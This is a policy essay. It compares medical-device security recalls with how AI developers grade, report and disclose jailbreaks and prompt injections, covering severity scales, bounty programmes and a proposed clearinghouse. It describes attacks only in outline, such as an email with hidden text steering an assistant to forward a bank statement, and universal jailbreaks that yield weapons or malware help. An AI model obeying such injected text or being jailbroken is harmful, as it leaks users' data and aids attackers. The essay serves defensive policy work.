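The transmitter patch had a side effect in patients who had not received the new firmware. In *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*, Qian, Channels and colleagues describe a 56-year-old woman whose defibrillator gave her painful shocks while she sat on her couch. Her transmitter had the patch, but her implant still ran the old firmware despite frequent checks. When the transmitter connected and disconnected several times in quick succession, the old firmware treated this pattern as a possible attack and switched the implant into its backup mode.

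In that mode the defibrillator treated any heart rate above 146 beats per minute as dangerous, whereas her doctors had set thresholds of 160 and 214. She also occasionally had a fast, irregular but apparently harmless rhythm, which the implant most likely misclassified as lethal. Her doctors couldn't confirm this because the backup mode keeps no recordings. About 0.3% of some 83,000 comparable defibrillators had gone into backup mode the same way, all of them without the firmware update. The new firmware responds to a suspected attack by switching off the radio instead. After this case the clinic asked all its patients with old firmware to come in, and 61 did, with no adverse reactions.

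The only known injuries in the Abbott case came from the repairs, not the flaws. The repairs may still have been justified, because an attack on unpatched implants could have done much more harm than a few dozen bad updates. But these injuries show why the FDA insists that a fix must not add more risk than the flaw did, and why a fix in one component needs testing with old versions of the others.

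Some evidence links changes to devices more generally with recalls. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 high-risk devices approved between 2008 and 2019. Manufacturers obtained approval for 10,776 later changes to them, and 97 of the devices (26%) had at least one recall. Each additional change per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious class of recall.

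This is weak evidence against security patches in particular, because two-thirds of the changes concerned manufacturing processes such as sterilisation and only 15% concerned design or components. The study also can't show that the changes caused the recalls, since a complicated device in heavy use may have many of both. For AI, the finding mostly supports testing each repair before release, which a short legal deadline would make harder.

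### Medtronic, 2019, and the monitors of 2025: no patch to install

Some flawed devices cannot be repaired. In June 2019 the FDA warned that an outsider could change the settings of certain Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps. Too much insulin can bring a patient's blood sugar dangerously low, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. No update could fix the flaw, so Medtronic recalled 11 models. The FDA recommended replacing them with pumps that had better protection. It advised patients waiting for a replacement to keep the pump within their control, keep its serial number private, and watch its alarms and their blood sugar.

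The FDA's list omits who discovered the flaw and how many patients got a new pump. The general danger had been public since at least 2012, when Kramer and colleagues mentioned that a man with diabetes had shown he could hack his own pump. After the recall, in September 2022, the FDA warned of a flaw in another Medtronic line, the MiniMed 600 series, that a nearby attacker could use while a patient was pairing the pump with its other components. Medtronic responded with instructions for users.

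The January 2025 warning concerned two patient monitors, the Contec CMS8000 and the Epsimed MN-120, which display vital signs in hospitals and homes. Their software contained a backdoor, a hidden way past its security controls. Outsiders could take over a monitor remotely, and the flaws also exposed patients' personal and health information. No patch was available when the FDA published its warning. The agency told users to unplug the network cable, turn off the wireless connection and use the monitor only at the bedside. It told anyone who relied on remote monitoring to stop using the device. The FDA's list again omits who found the flaws and how many monitors were disconnected.

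In the Abbott case, the FDA notified patients once the transmitter patch was ready, but it warned about the monitors before a patch was ready. Warning early makes sense if users can do something useful right away, such as unplugging a cable. Users can't take a similar step against most jailbreaks.

### Old equipment and long chains

Medical devices last much longer than ordinary software. For *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* (2023), Bracciale, Loreti and Bianchi searched 92 million public purchase records from 36 countries for devices later found to have a known vulnerability. They found 14,478 purchases of such devices by 1,241 health facilities. About 20% of the vulnerabilities were critical (a CVSS score of at least 9), compared with 9.8% for software in general. On average, a vulnerability became public 3.2 years after the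 purchase.

That average measures how long a hospital owned a flawed device before it or the public could know about the flaw, not how long the repair took. A faster patch would not have shortened it. Italy and Romania account for about three-quarters of the purchases, and the records don't show which devices have since been repaired, so the study is better evidence of exposure than of the state of hospitals today.

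The most common weakness, in 9% of cases, was a password or similar credential fixed in the device's code. The FDA had advised manufacturers against this in its first warning in 2013. Some of the purchases predate that advice, and most were outside the United States. Even so, design advice seems to be slow to affect the devices in use, because hospitals keep them for years.

Once a flaw is public, the repair has to pass through several organisations. If the flaw is in a supplier's software, the supplier writes a patch. The device manufacturer then studies the patch's effect on the device, tests it and has it certified. The hospital checks that it won't disrupt care, and somebody installs it on each machine. Kramer and colleagues looked at this last step in 523 software recalls from 2002 to 2010. Although 82% mentioned an upgrade, only 2.5% listed it as available online. For most of the highest-risk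 recalls, the manufacturer sent a representative or had the device shipped back.

Sometimes a software patch isn't enough. In 2021 the manufacturer Fresenius Kabi released new software for 13 vulnerabilities in an infusion system, but about 1,200 pumps also needed new hardware. Manufacturers can also lose track of their products. Bracciale and colleagues cite a ventilator recall, for a health hazard unrelated to security, in which 8,957 machines were still unaccounted for after two years.

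### How much of this applies to hosted AI

The device regime got results. Hospitals and patients received product-specific warnings with instructions, even about flaws that the manufacturer had at first disputed. Abbott built the fix into every pacemaker it made from 28 August 2017, and an outside security firm checked that the fix worked. But in the Hospira and Abbott cases, outsiders found the flaws and made them public, so the regime depended on people who did not always put patients first.

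The slowest step was reaching devices already in use, and this is where hosted AI differs most. A hosted model resembles Abbott's transmitter more than its pacemaker, because the provider doesn't need to find 465,000 people, book clinic visits or replace hardware. A provider that took two years to get a finished safeguard to a quarter of its users would have no comparable excuse. Open-weight models are closer to the old insulin pumps, except that the developer usually doesn't know who has them.

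But logistics explain only part of the delay. Developing, testing and approving the fix took up the year between the Muddy Waters report and the first pacemaker update that a clinic could install. AI developers also have to develop and test their fixes. Abbott had a definite fault to correct in how its pacemakers checked commands, but a jailbreak often can't be traced to a fault in a single place.

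Distributing a repair instantly also distributes any mistake in it. When a provider changes a hosted model, it changes every product built on it, including products that deployers tested only with the old version. This kind of mismatch, between a component that had changed and one that had not, hurt the woman with the defibrillator. A provider can limit the danger by trying a repair on a small share of traffic first and keeping the old version ready in case something breaks, which Abbott could not easily do with firmware in devices implanted in patients.

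The argument for delaying a fix is also weaker for AI. Doctors could reasonably put off the pacemaker update because an attack needed a skilled person near the patient and nobody had reported one. An attacker can type a jailbreak from anywhere, and once somebody has published the wording, a person with no skill can copy it.

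## Deciding whether a flaw is a defect and how serious it is

A duty to report or repair flaws needs a threshold, because people get around AI safeguards all the time, usually with harmless results. The pupil who got a complete solution out of a homework tutor had jailbroken it. Other users coax a model into revealing its system prompt, which contains its developer's instructions. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes its system prompts. If every such case triggered a legal deadline, developers would spend much of their time on trivial cases, and regulators would have trouble finding the few reports that matter.

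### Whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability

Security bodies and AI companies disagree about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. On the broadest view, every working bypass is one. CERT/CC came close to this view when it logged the fictional-scenario jailbreak as a vulnerability. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for ranking software security risks, also treats jailbreaking as a security matter. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security professionals, prompt injection (which the article takes to include jailbreaking) came first in both the 2023 and 2025 editions of OWASP's list of risks to applications built on language models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every jailbreak to be reportable and each developer to publish its criteria for a severe one.

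Anthropic takes a narrower view and counts a bypass only if it affects security. Soon after the company launched Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken it. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a true jailbreak because the technique had not got past the separate classifiers that guard subjects such as bioweapons. The company's rewards for researchers follow the same logic. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of classifiers that protect information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI runs a bounty programme covering the same kinds of weapons. Transluce's policy is also narrow, but it adds the condition that a feasible fix exists.

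Other companies treat a bypass as a problem with the model's content and keep it out of their security programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose programmes cover problems such as stolen company data and broken logins. SpaceXAI's policy puts "model issues" out of scope and gives an email address for them. DeepSeek, which rejected CERT/CC's label, also belongs in this group. These companies may still think jailbreaks are harmful but exclude them because a security team that repairs login pages may be the wrong team to retrain a model.

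Still, a person attacked with a jailbroken model's help is harmed just as much if the company classifies the jailbreak as a "content" problem. The FDA avoids most of this dispute by tying a device maker's duties to the risk a flaw poses. An AI rule could do the same by counting every bypass as a flaw but requiring action only on serious ones. The rule would need a way to measure how serious each bypass is.

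### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, after the government order over the reported Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

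An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the part that works.
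- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack. A jailbreak that succeeds with one prompt scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
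- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization, which can look similar, concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak that produces excellent attack code, but only for someone who can guide a model through a hundred carefully written prompts, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

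The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the company's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

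The tutorial example shows why Anthropic stops scoring when the capability gain is zero. Suppose its prompt was famous, worked at the first attempt and also produced a dozen other textbook exercises. It would collect points for discoverability, ease and breadth, and if the points were simply added up, it could rank above a secret technique that gave real help to a criminal. Those three axes describe how far and how fast a harm could spread, so they matter only if the technique can cause harm.

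Adding the scores can also make a jailbreak look too mild. If a technique works on only one vulnerability and its finder has kept it confidential, it scores nothing on two of the four axes. But the vulnerability might be an unknown hole in software that half of the world's banks use. Anthropic therefore lets the assessor raise the calculated level but never lower it. The draft gives three possible reasons for raising it: an output dangerous enough to need a response by itself, a jailbreak that nobody can mitigate soon, and one that becomes much worse in combination with other open flaws. Whereas Anthropic may rate a jailbreak as more serious because it is hard to fix, Transluce's policy excludes flaws that have no feasible fix. Anthropic's approach suits a legal duty better, since a developer should not escape the duty because its product is especially hard to repair.

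Discoverability is a more awkward axis for the law. It makes sense as a measure of urgency, because a public jailbreak needs a faster response than a secret one. But if it also determined whether a developer had to repair a jailbreak, the obligation might begin only when somebody published the technique, and the best time for a quiet repair is before that. A rule could instead use discoverability only to decide how soon the repair is due.

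### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, free software that many programs use to keep logs. The vulnerability became public in December 2021 and received the maximum severity rating of 10, according to *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025).

In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, somebody jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell. Two versions are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. The jailbreak counts as severe because an attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of servers before their owners knew of the danger. In the third version, somebody gets the same result from a model today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the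 jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three versions, so the difference in severity comes from the alternatives available to the attacker.

The zero applies to the jailbreak, not to Log4Shell itself. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* cites CISA's finding that it is still among the most commonly exploited vulnerabilities, because so many programs contain old copies of Log4j. The example also covers only finding the flaw. A jailbroken model that could break into thousands of unpatched servers without further help might still give an attacker a substantial gain, even though the flaw has long been public. An assessor therefore has to choose carefully which task to compare with existing tools.

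### Other ways to measure seriousness

CNAS proposed four axes on 26 June 2026, a few days before Anthropic first outlined its criteria. "Universality" ranges from a jailbreak that works for a single prompt to one that works across several fields. "Depth" is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or during long tasks that an agent carries out alone. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the model's output is, and capabilities already available elsewhere rank near the bottom. "Diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

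The two proposals overlap considerably, but Anthropic's has no axis for depth. This omission matters now that models work as agents, since a jailbreak that lasts through hours of a model's independent work can do more than one that yields a single answer. The CNAS proposal has no separate measure of the effort needed to turn a jailbreak into an attack, and it gives no scores or rule for combining its axes.

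CVSS and the FDA's matrix of exploitability and harm, both described earlier, differ from these two proposals in a more basic way:

| | CJS scale | CNAS axes | CVSS | FDA matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm it measures | Help given to cyberattackers | Dangerous output in any field | Damage to computer systems and data | Injury to patients |
| Depends on what other tools can do | Yes | Partly | No | No |
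| Who rates | Usually the developer | US government | Usually the vendor or a public database | Device manufacturer |
| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | A judgement on each axis | Score from 0 to 10 | Controlled or uncontrolled |

CVSS measures losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether an attacker can read data, change it or make a system stop working. A jailbreak may cause none of these in the system where it happens. The chatbot keeps running and leaks no customer data, and the damage occurs later, on somebody else's computer. CVSS would therefore understate the severity of many jailbreaks, so a separate scale for them is reasonable.

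Experience with CVSS also suggests caution about using any severity score to decide what to repair first. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites research which found that prioritising flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A severe flaw may be on a machine that no attacker can reach, while criminals exploit a milder one every day. Security teams can now add a score called EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to the newsletter, EPSS lets organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the work of a CVSS-based strategy. A similar estimate for jailbreaks would need records of real misuse, most of which AI developers hold privately.

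### When every model has the same flaw

Comparing a jailbroken model with existing tools helps show how much a fix would hinder attackers. Anthropic made this comparison for the jailbreak that led to the June order. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 alone would barely have hindered an attacker.

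Suppose attackers can trick three companies' models into writing the same computer worm. Each company tests the other two models, finds that they can write it too, and gives its own jailbreak a zero for capability gain. All three have applied the scale correctly, yet none of them has to repair a flaw that endangers the public. A device manufacturer has no such excuse, because an insulin pump that a stranger can reprogram is no safer when rival pumps have the same fault.

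A developer can lower its scores with its own products, because releasing a more capable model raises the baseline for all later models, including the developer's own. Of the eight models that Anthropic named as able to reproduce the demonstration, five were other versions of Claude.

The assessment also depends heavily on whether the baseline includes what rival models do once jailbroken. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, tested four frontier models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It did not break Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If jailbroken rivals count, anyone with $300 can reach the baseline, and the least secure developer's weak safeguards lower the standard that even the most careful developer has to meet.

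Defenders of the comparison can reply that repairs have drawbacks. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Inconveniencing honest programmers seems wasteful if attackers can get the same thing elsewhere. This is a good argument about which repairs a single company should make first, but a weaker one against a duty that binds all developers, because attackers would then have fewer alternatives.

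A rule could keep the comparison but limit the baseline, for example by counting public scanners and manuals and excluding other models that have the same flaw. It could instead set minimum safeguards that apply whatever rivals do. FAR.AI published such a minimum with its leaderboard and built it entirely from defences that some developers already run. This compares each developer with its more careful competitors, so it can't use a weak rival as an excuse. Neither approach is settled. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called the choice of baseline an "open question" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

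### Who does the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks reported to them, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to grade them too low. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. A flaw that gets the highest grade from one company "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers, so he has seen this first-hand, but he would also benefit if outside testers had a larger role.

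Anthropic's floor only partly prevents this, because a company can't lower the level after adding up the scores but can still enter scores that are too low. This is easiest with capability gain, where a single debatable zero ends the assessment.

Device manufacturers grade their own flaws too, but under a regulator that can take action against them. For AI, CNAS would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, work with the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported attack, test it on other companies' models and judge the risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually hand the grading to an independent clearinghouse. Until then, they want researchers to be able to appeal to an outside expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include the overrulings. Resilient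 Cyber would prefer a standards body such as OWASP to maintain the scale. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project, but the comparison with software vendors who score their own bugs is fair.

So far, the industry has done this work itself. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists its member firms as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of these, Google and Meta, exclude jailbreaks from their own vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not listed. A shared scale would make grades easier to compare, but the companies being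 graded would still set the criteria.

### Harms outside cybersecurity

The CJS scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak that got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent would have no CJS level. The cybersecurity classifiers that the scale accompanies also don't cover fraud that involves no hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want developers to extend it to other catastrophic risks.

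The axes should transfer fairly well, and CNAS already applies its version across fields. Measuring capability gain would be harder. An engineer can run attack code on an isolated computer and compare it with the output of a public tool, but nobody can responsibly test instructions for a pathogen. Assessors would have to rely more on expert opinion, which leaves more room for a developer to argue for a score of zero. For these weapons, it might be safer to attach duties to any universal jailbreak, as Anthropic did with its $25,000 reward, without requiring proof of how much an attacker gained.

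A severity scale also doesn't settle which level should trigger a duty. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A legal threshold would have to be much lower to be useful. CNAS suggests matching the response to the risk, with options ranging from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access.

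### Why the same injection can be mild or severe

Prompt injections should be measured differently, by what the system can read and do. Capability gain is close to irrelevant, because a stranger who tricks an email agent into sending him a bank statement has learned nothing about hacking. Resilient Cyber notes that the same technique creates completely different risks in a customer service chatbot and in a model that controls a company's live systems.

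CVSS suits this case better, because an injection does its damage in the system it enters. Suppose that a stranger sends an email with hidden text telling the user's AI assistant to find her latest bank statement and forward it to him. Version 3.1 of CVSS calculates a score from two parts. One is how easy the attack is. Here the attacker works over the internet, needs no account and faces no special obstacles, but the user has to ask the assistant to process her mail. The standard weights for these facts give

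8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.8.

The other part is the impact:

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one.

If the assistant can only read and summarise mail, it can't forward anything. The worst direct result is a misleading summary, which is a low loss of integrity. If it can send email, the statement reaches the stranger, which is a high loss of confidentiality, and a message goes out in the user's name without her consent. An agent that also runs a company's servers could lose, alter or shut down almost anything if the hidden text told it to. CVSS adds the two parts and rounds up to the next tenth:

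| System that reads the email | Ease | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Agent that can send email | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Agent that also controls servers | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8.8 |

The read-only assistant's flaw is medium severity and the other two are high under the severity bands in ProperSky's *What the 10 means on a CVSS score*. The attack is equally easy in all three systems, so the difference in severity comes entirely from what the designers let the model do.

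These scores are rough, partly because CVSS has no metric for the chance that a model will ignore the hidden text. A read-only assistant may also be less safe than it looks if an attacker can plant a link in its summary and the user clicks it. OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI that focuses first on the risks of agents. It had reached version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it.

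The model's developer usually can't do this calculation because it doesn't know what each customer has connected to the model. The deployer knows this and can lower the score without changing the model, for example by requiring the user to approve every outgoing message. But the deployer has to repeat the rating whenever the product changes. If a company lets its read-only assistant send messages, every injection flaw in the assistant becomes more serious, even if nobody has discovered a new one.

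## Reporting flaws and disclosing them

Developers and deployers can grade only the flaws they know about, and outsiders find many flaws. Someone who discovers a jailbreak can tell the company, sell the technique, post it online or do nothing. For ordinary software, researchers and vendors have spent decades developing a procedure that makes it worthwhile to tell the company.

### How software security does it

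Suppose a researcher finds that a clinic's booking program lets strangers read other people's appointments. Coordinated disclosure then has five steps:

1. She reports the flaw privately to the vendor and explains how to reproduce it.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and confirms the flaw.
3. They agree on an embargo, a limited period during which neither publishes the details. It traditionally lasts a few months.
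4. The vendor writes a fix and distributes it.
5. They publish an advisory that names the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw.

The embargo gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and a deadline that encourages it to hurry. If many vendors use the flawed component, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can take the report, notify them all, negotiate an embargo and publish the advisory once fixes are out, so that no vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely.

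Anthropic follows similar rules when its models find flaws in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before the company reports it, and the report includes a candidate patch if Anthropic's tools have produced one. Anthropic may publish the details sooner if they are already public or if defenders need them during an attack, and may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

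This procedure is under strain even for software, because it dates from a time when flaws were hard to find. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had led to formal reports of 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had patched only 75 by 22 May. Maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Jailbreaks may be just as plentiful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Negotiating a separate embargo for each would be hopeless, so a workable scheme would have to group similar jailbreaks.

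### Finding somebody to tell

The first step, reporting a flaw, fails if the company has no way to receive a report. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Woods and Li looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from nine lists of AI products by the research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, standard security contact files, search engines and the companies' own websites.

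They found no public reporting channel at 96 of the vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and about 16% accepted reports without paying. The remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. Only 8% of model makers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science platform vendors.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. The researchers counted how often these vendors' policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope. Some of the results were:

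| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction of the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept reports of AI flaws that resemble ordinary security failures, such as a leak of customer data, but are much less willing to accept reports that a model said something harmful. They accept prompt injection reports fairly readily, probably because prompt injection can expose a customer's data.

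These numbers are small. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks, for example, represents three of eleven mentions. Vendors may also address AI flaws that their policies don't mention. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, omits them, but the company has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study ends in August 2025, and policies were changing quickly. More than fifteen vendors had already revised their rules on AI flaws that year.

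Even a published channel can be hard to find or interpret. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes prompt injections as out of scope, whereas *FLARE-AI* found that Google's programme accepts three of the company's four categories of prompt attack. The accounts probably differ because Google uses other channels for attacks that only produce bad content.

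### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing jailbreaks completely "may be completely infeasible". The first reason applies to the pupil with the homework tutor but not to a jailbreak that helps somebody build a weapon.

Meta excludes some AI flaws because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". A model may indeed refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, but a researcher can report a success rate and let the company repeat the test. GitHub accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability, which is reasonable if the risks really are low.

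OpenAI has argued that bounty programmes are a poor fit for flaws in a model, because these are not standalone bugs that it can fix directly. Google similarly holds that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right and companies should avoid promising quick repairs, they still have good reason to take detailed reports, because engineers who work on a problem for years need to know which attacks succeed. OpenAI now runs a bounty for jailbreaks related to weapons, so it seems to have accepted the need for such reports in the gravest cases.

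### Reports without an answer

Google invites people to report jailbreaks through its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. A separate form for legal complaints carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither has a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak, which an engineer would most need to know.

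Their worst experience was with SpaceXAI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the company's address for model issues. His screenshots included redacted evidence of clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

This is one researcher's account, and an automated reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report. But he couldn't tell whether SpaceXAI was repairing the flaw, had dismissed it or had never opened the message. A real acknowledgement takes little effort and removes this uncertainty, and the FDA recommends that device makers send one for every report. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 65% of those that mentioned AI included a commitment on how the vendor would respond, compared with 31% of the others.

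Developers may sometimes choose not to answer reports, since a record of a known flaw could help a plaintiff in court. A duty to acknowledge reports within a few days would remove that advantage and would be much easier to meet than a duty to repair.

### Confidentiality without an end date

OpenAI and Anthropic currently pay bounties for weapons jailbreaks, but to take part researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported an early Anthropic programme with rewards of up to $15,000.

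Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mostly to these non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Unlike a software embargo, these restrictions have no end date. They also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. The company grades the report by criteria that the researcher cannot see. Anyone who refuses to sign has no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak.

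Some of this secrecy is justified. Instructions for making a nerve agent remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak that produced them, and the same prompt may work on another company's model. But a ban on discussing resolved flaws also hides how many there were and how long each stayed open, which helps the company more than the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could notify governments and other affected developers at any time.

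Anthropic already offers something close to this for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. After the Fable 5 suspension, it opened a programme for reporting such jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. The programme doesn't pay, which will put off some skilled people.

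Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government put pressure on it. Another reason may be that information about hacking helps defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic notes that security experts have long considered responsible publication a net benefit. Few people have a defensive use for a poison recipe, which would justify keeping the recipe secret for longer, but not hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed.

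### Several vendors and no fixed version

Software vendors can check lists of their products' components to see which products contain a flawed one. No such list shows which language models a jailbreak will work on, so somebody has to try it on each model, often in breach of the developer's usage rules. The company that receives the first report could run these tests, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement for its members to exchange such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much the members use it.

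An advisory is also harder to write for a jailbreak. The advisory for the booking program could tell clinics to install version 4.2, which would protect them from that flaw even if criminals read the advisory. A jailbreak advisory can't give an equivalent instruction, because the provider of a hosted model may change a classifier overnight without renaming the model, and outsiders cannot see the change. If the jailbreak fails the next day, the provider may have blocked it, or the attempt may just have been unlucky. A slightly different wording may still work.

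Longpre and colleagues found that most forms for reporting flaws have a field for the model's name but none for the other details a developer needs to reproduce the flaw. To reproduce a flaw in Claude, for example, Anthropic also needs to know the version, the mode and whether the researcher used the website, the API or another company's product.

Publishing a jailbreak prompt also does more harm than publishing most software flaws, because anyone can use the prompt as written. Other vendors may not have blocked it, and people who run open-weight models may never block it. Publication also helps ordinary readers less, because they have no update to install.

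### Sending one report to everyone

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to handle the problem of multiple vendors. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The systems' forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail.

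Suppose a researcher finds a wording that gets three companies' chatbots to help with malware. She opens the FLARE-AI form and answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because she answers yes to the second, the form shows further questions about misuse. She must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

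The system turns her answers into a report that other organisations' software can read and route automatically. It suggests recipients based on the models she named, which here would be the three developers and perhaps CERT/CC and a public database of AI incidents. She chooses who gets the report, and FLARE-AI sends it, or she can download it and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, so an intruder can't steal every unpatched jailbreak at once.

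This saves her from completing three forms, but the recipients can still ignore her report. FLARE-AI does not grade the flaw or negotiate an embargo, although CERT/CC can negotiate one if it accepts the case. FLARE-AI's creators have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Each additional recipient also increases the risk that a working jailbreak will leak.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

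Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to do the work that FLARE-AI leaves to others. It would accept reports all year, check who its reporters are and grade each jailbreak by a common standard. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. Developers could also use it to share examples of attacks for training their classifiers.

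After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish and would pay the finder a bounty from money that the developers contributed. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. These statistics might be its most useful product, because a legislator who wants to set a repair deadline now has no public record of how long repairs usually take.

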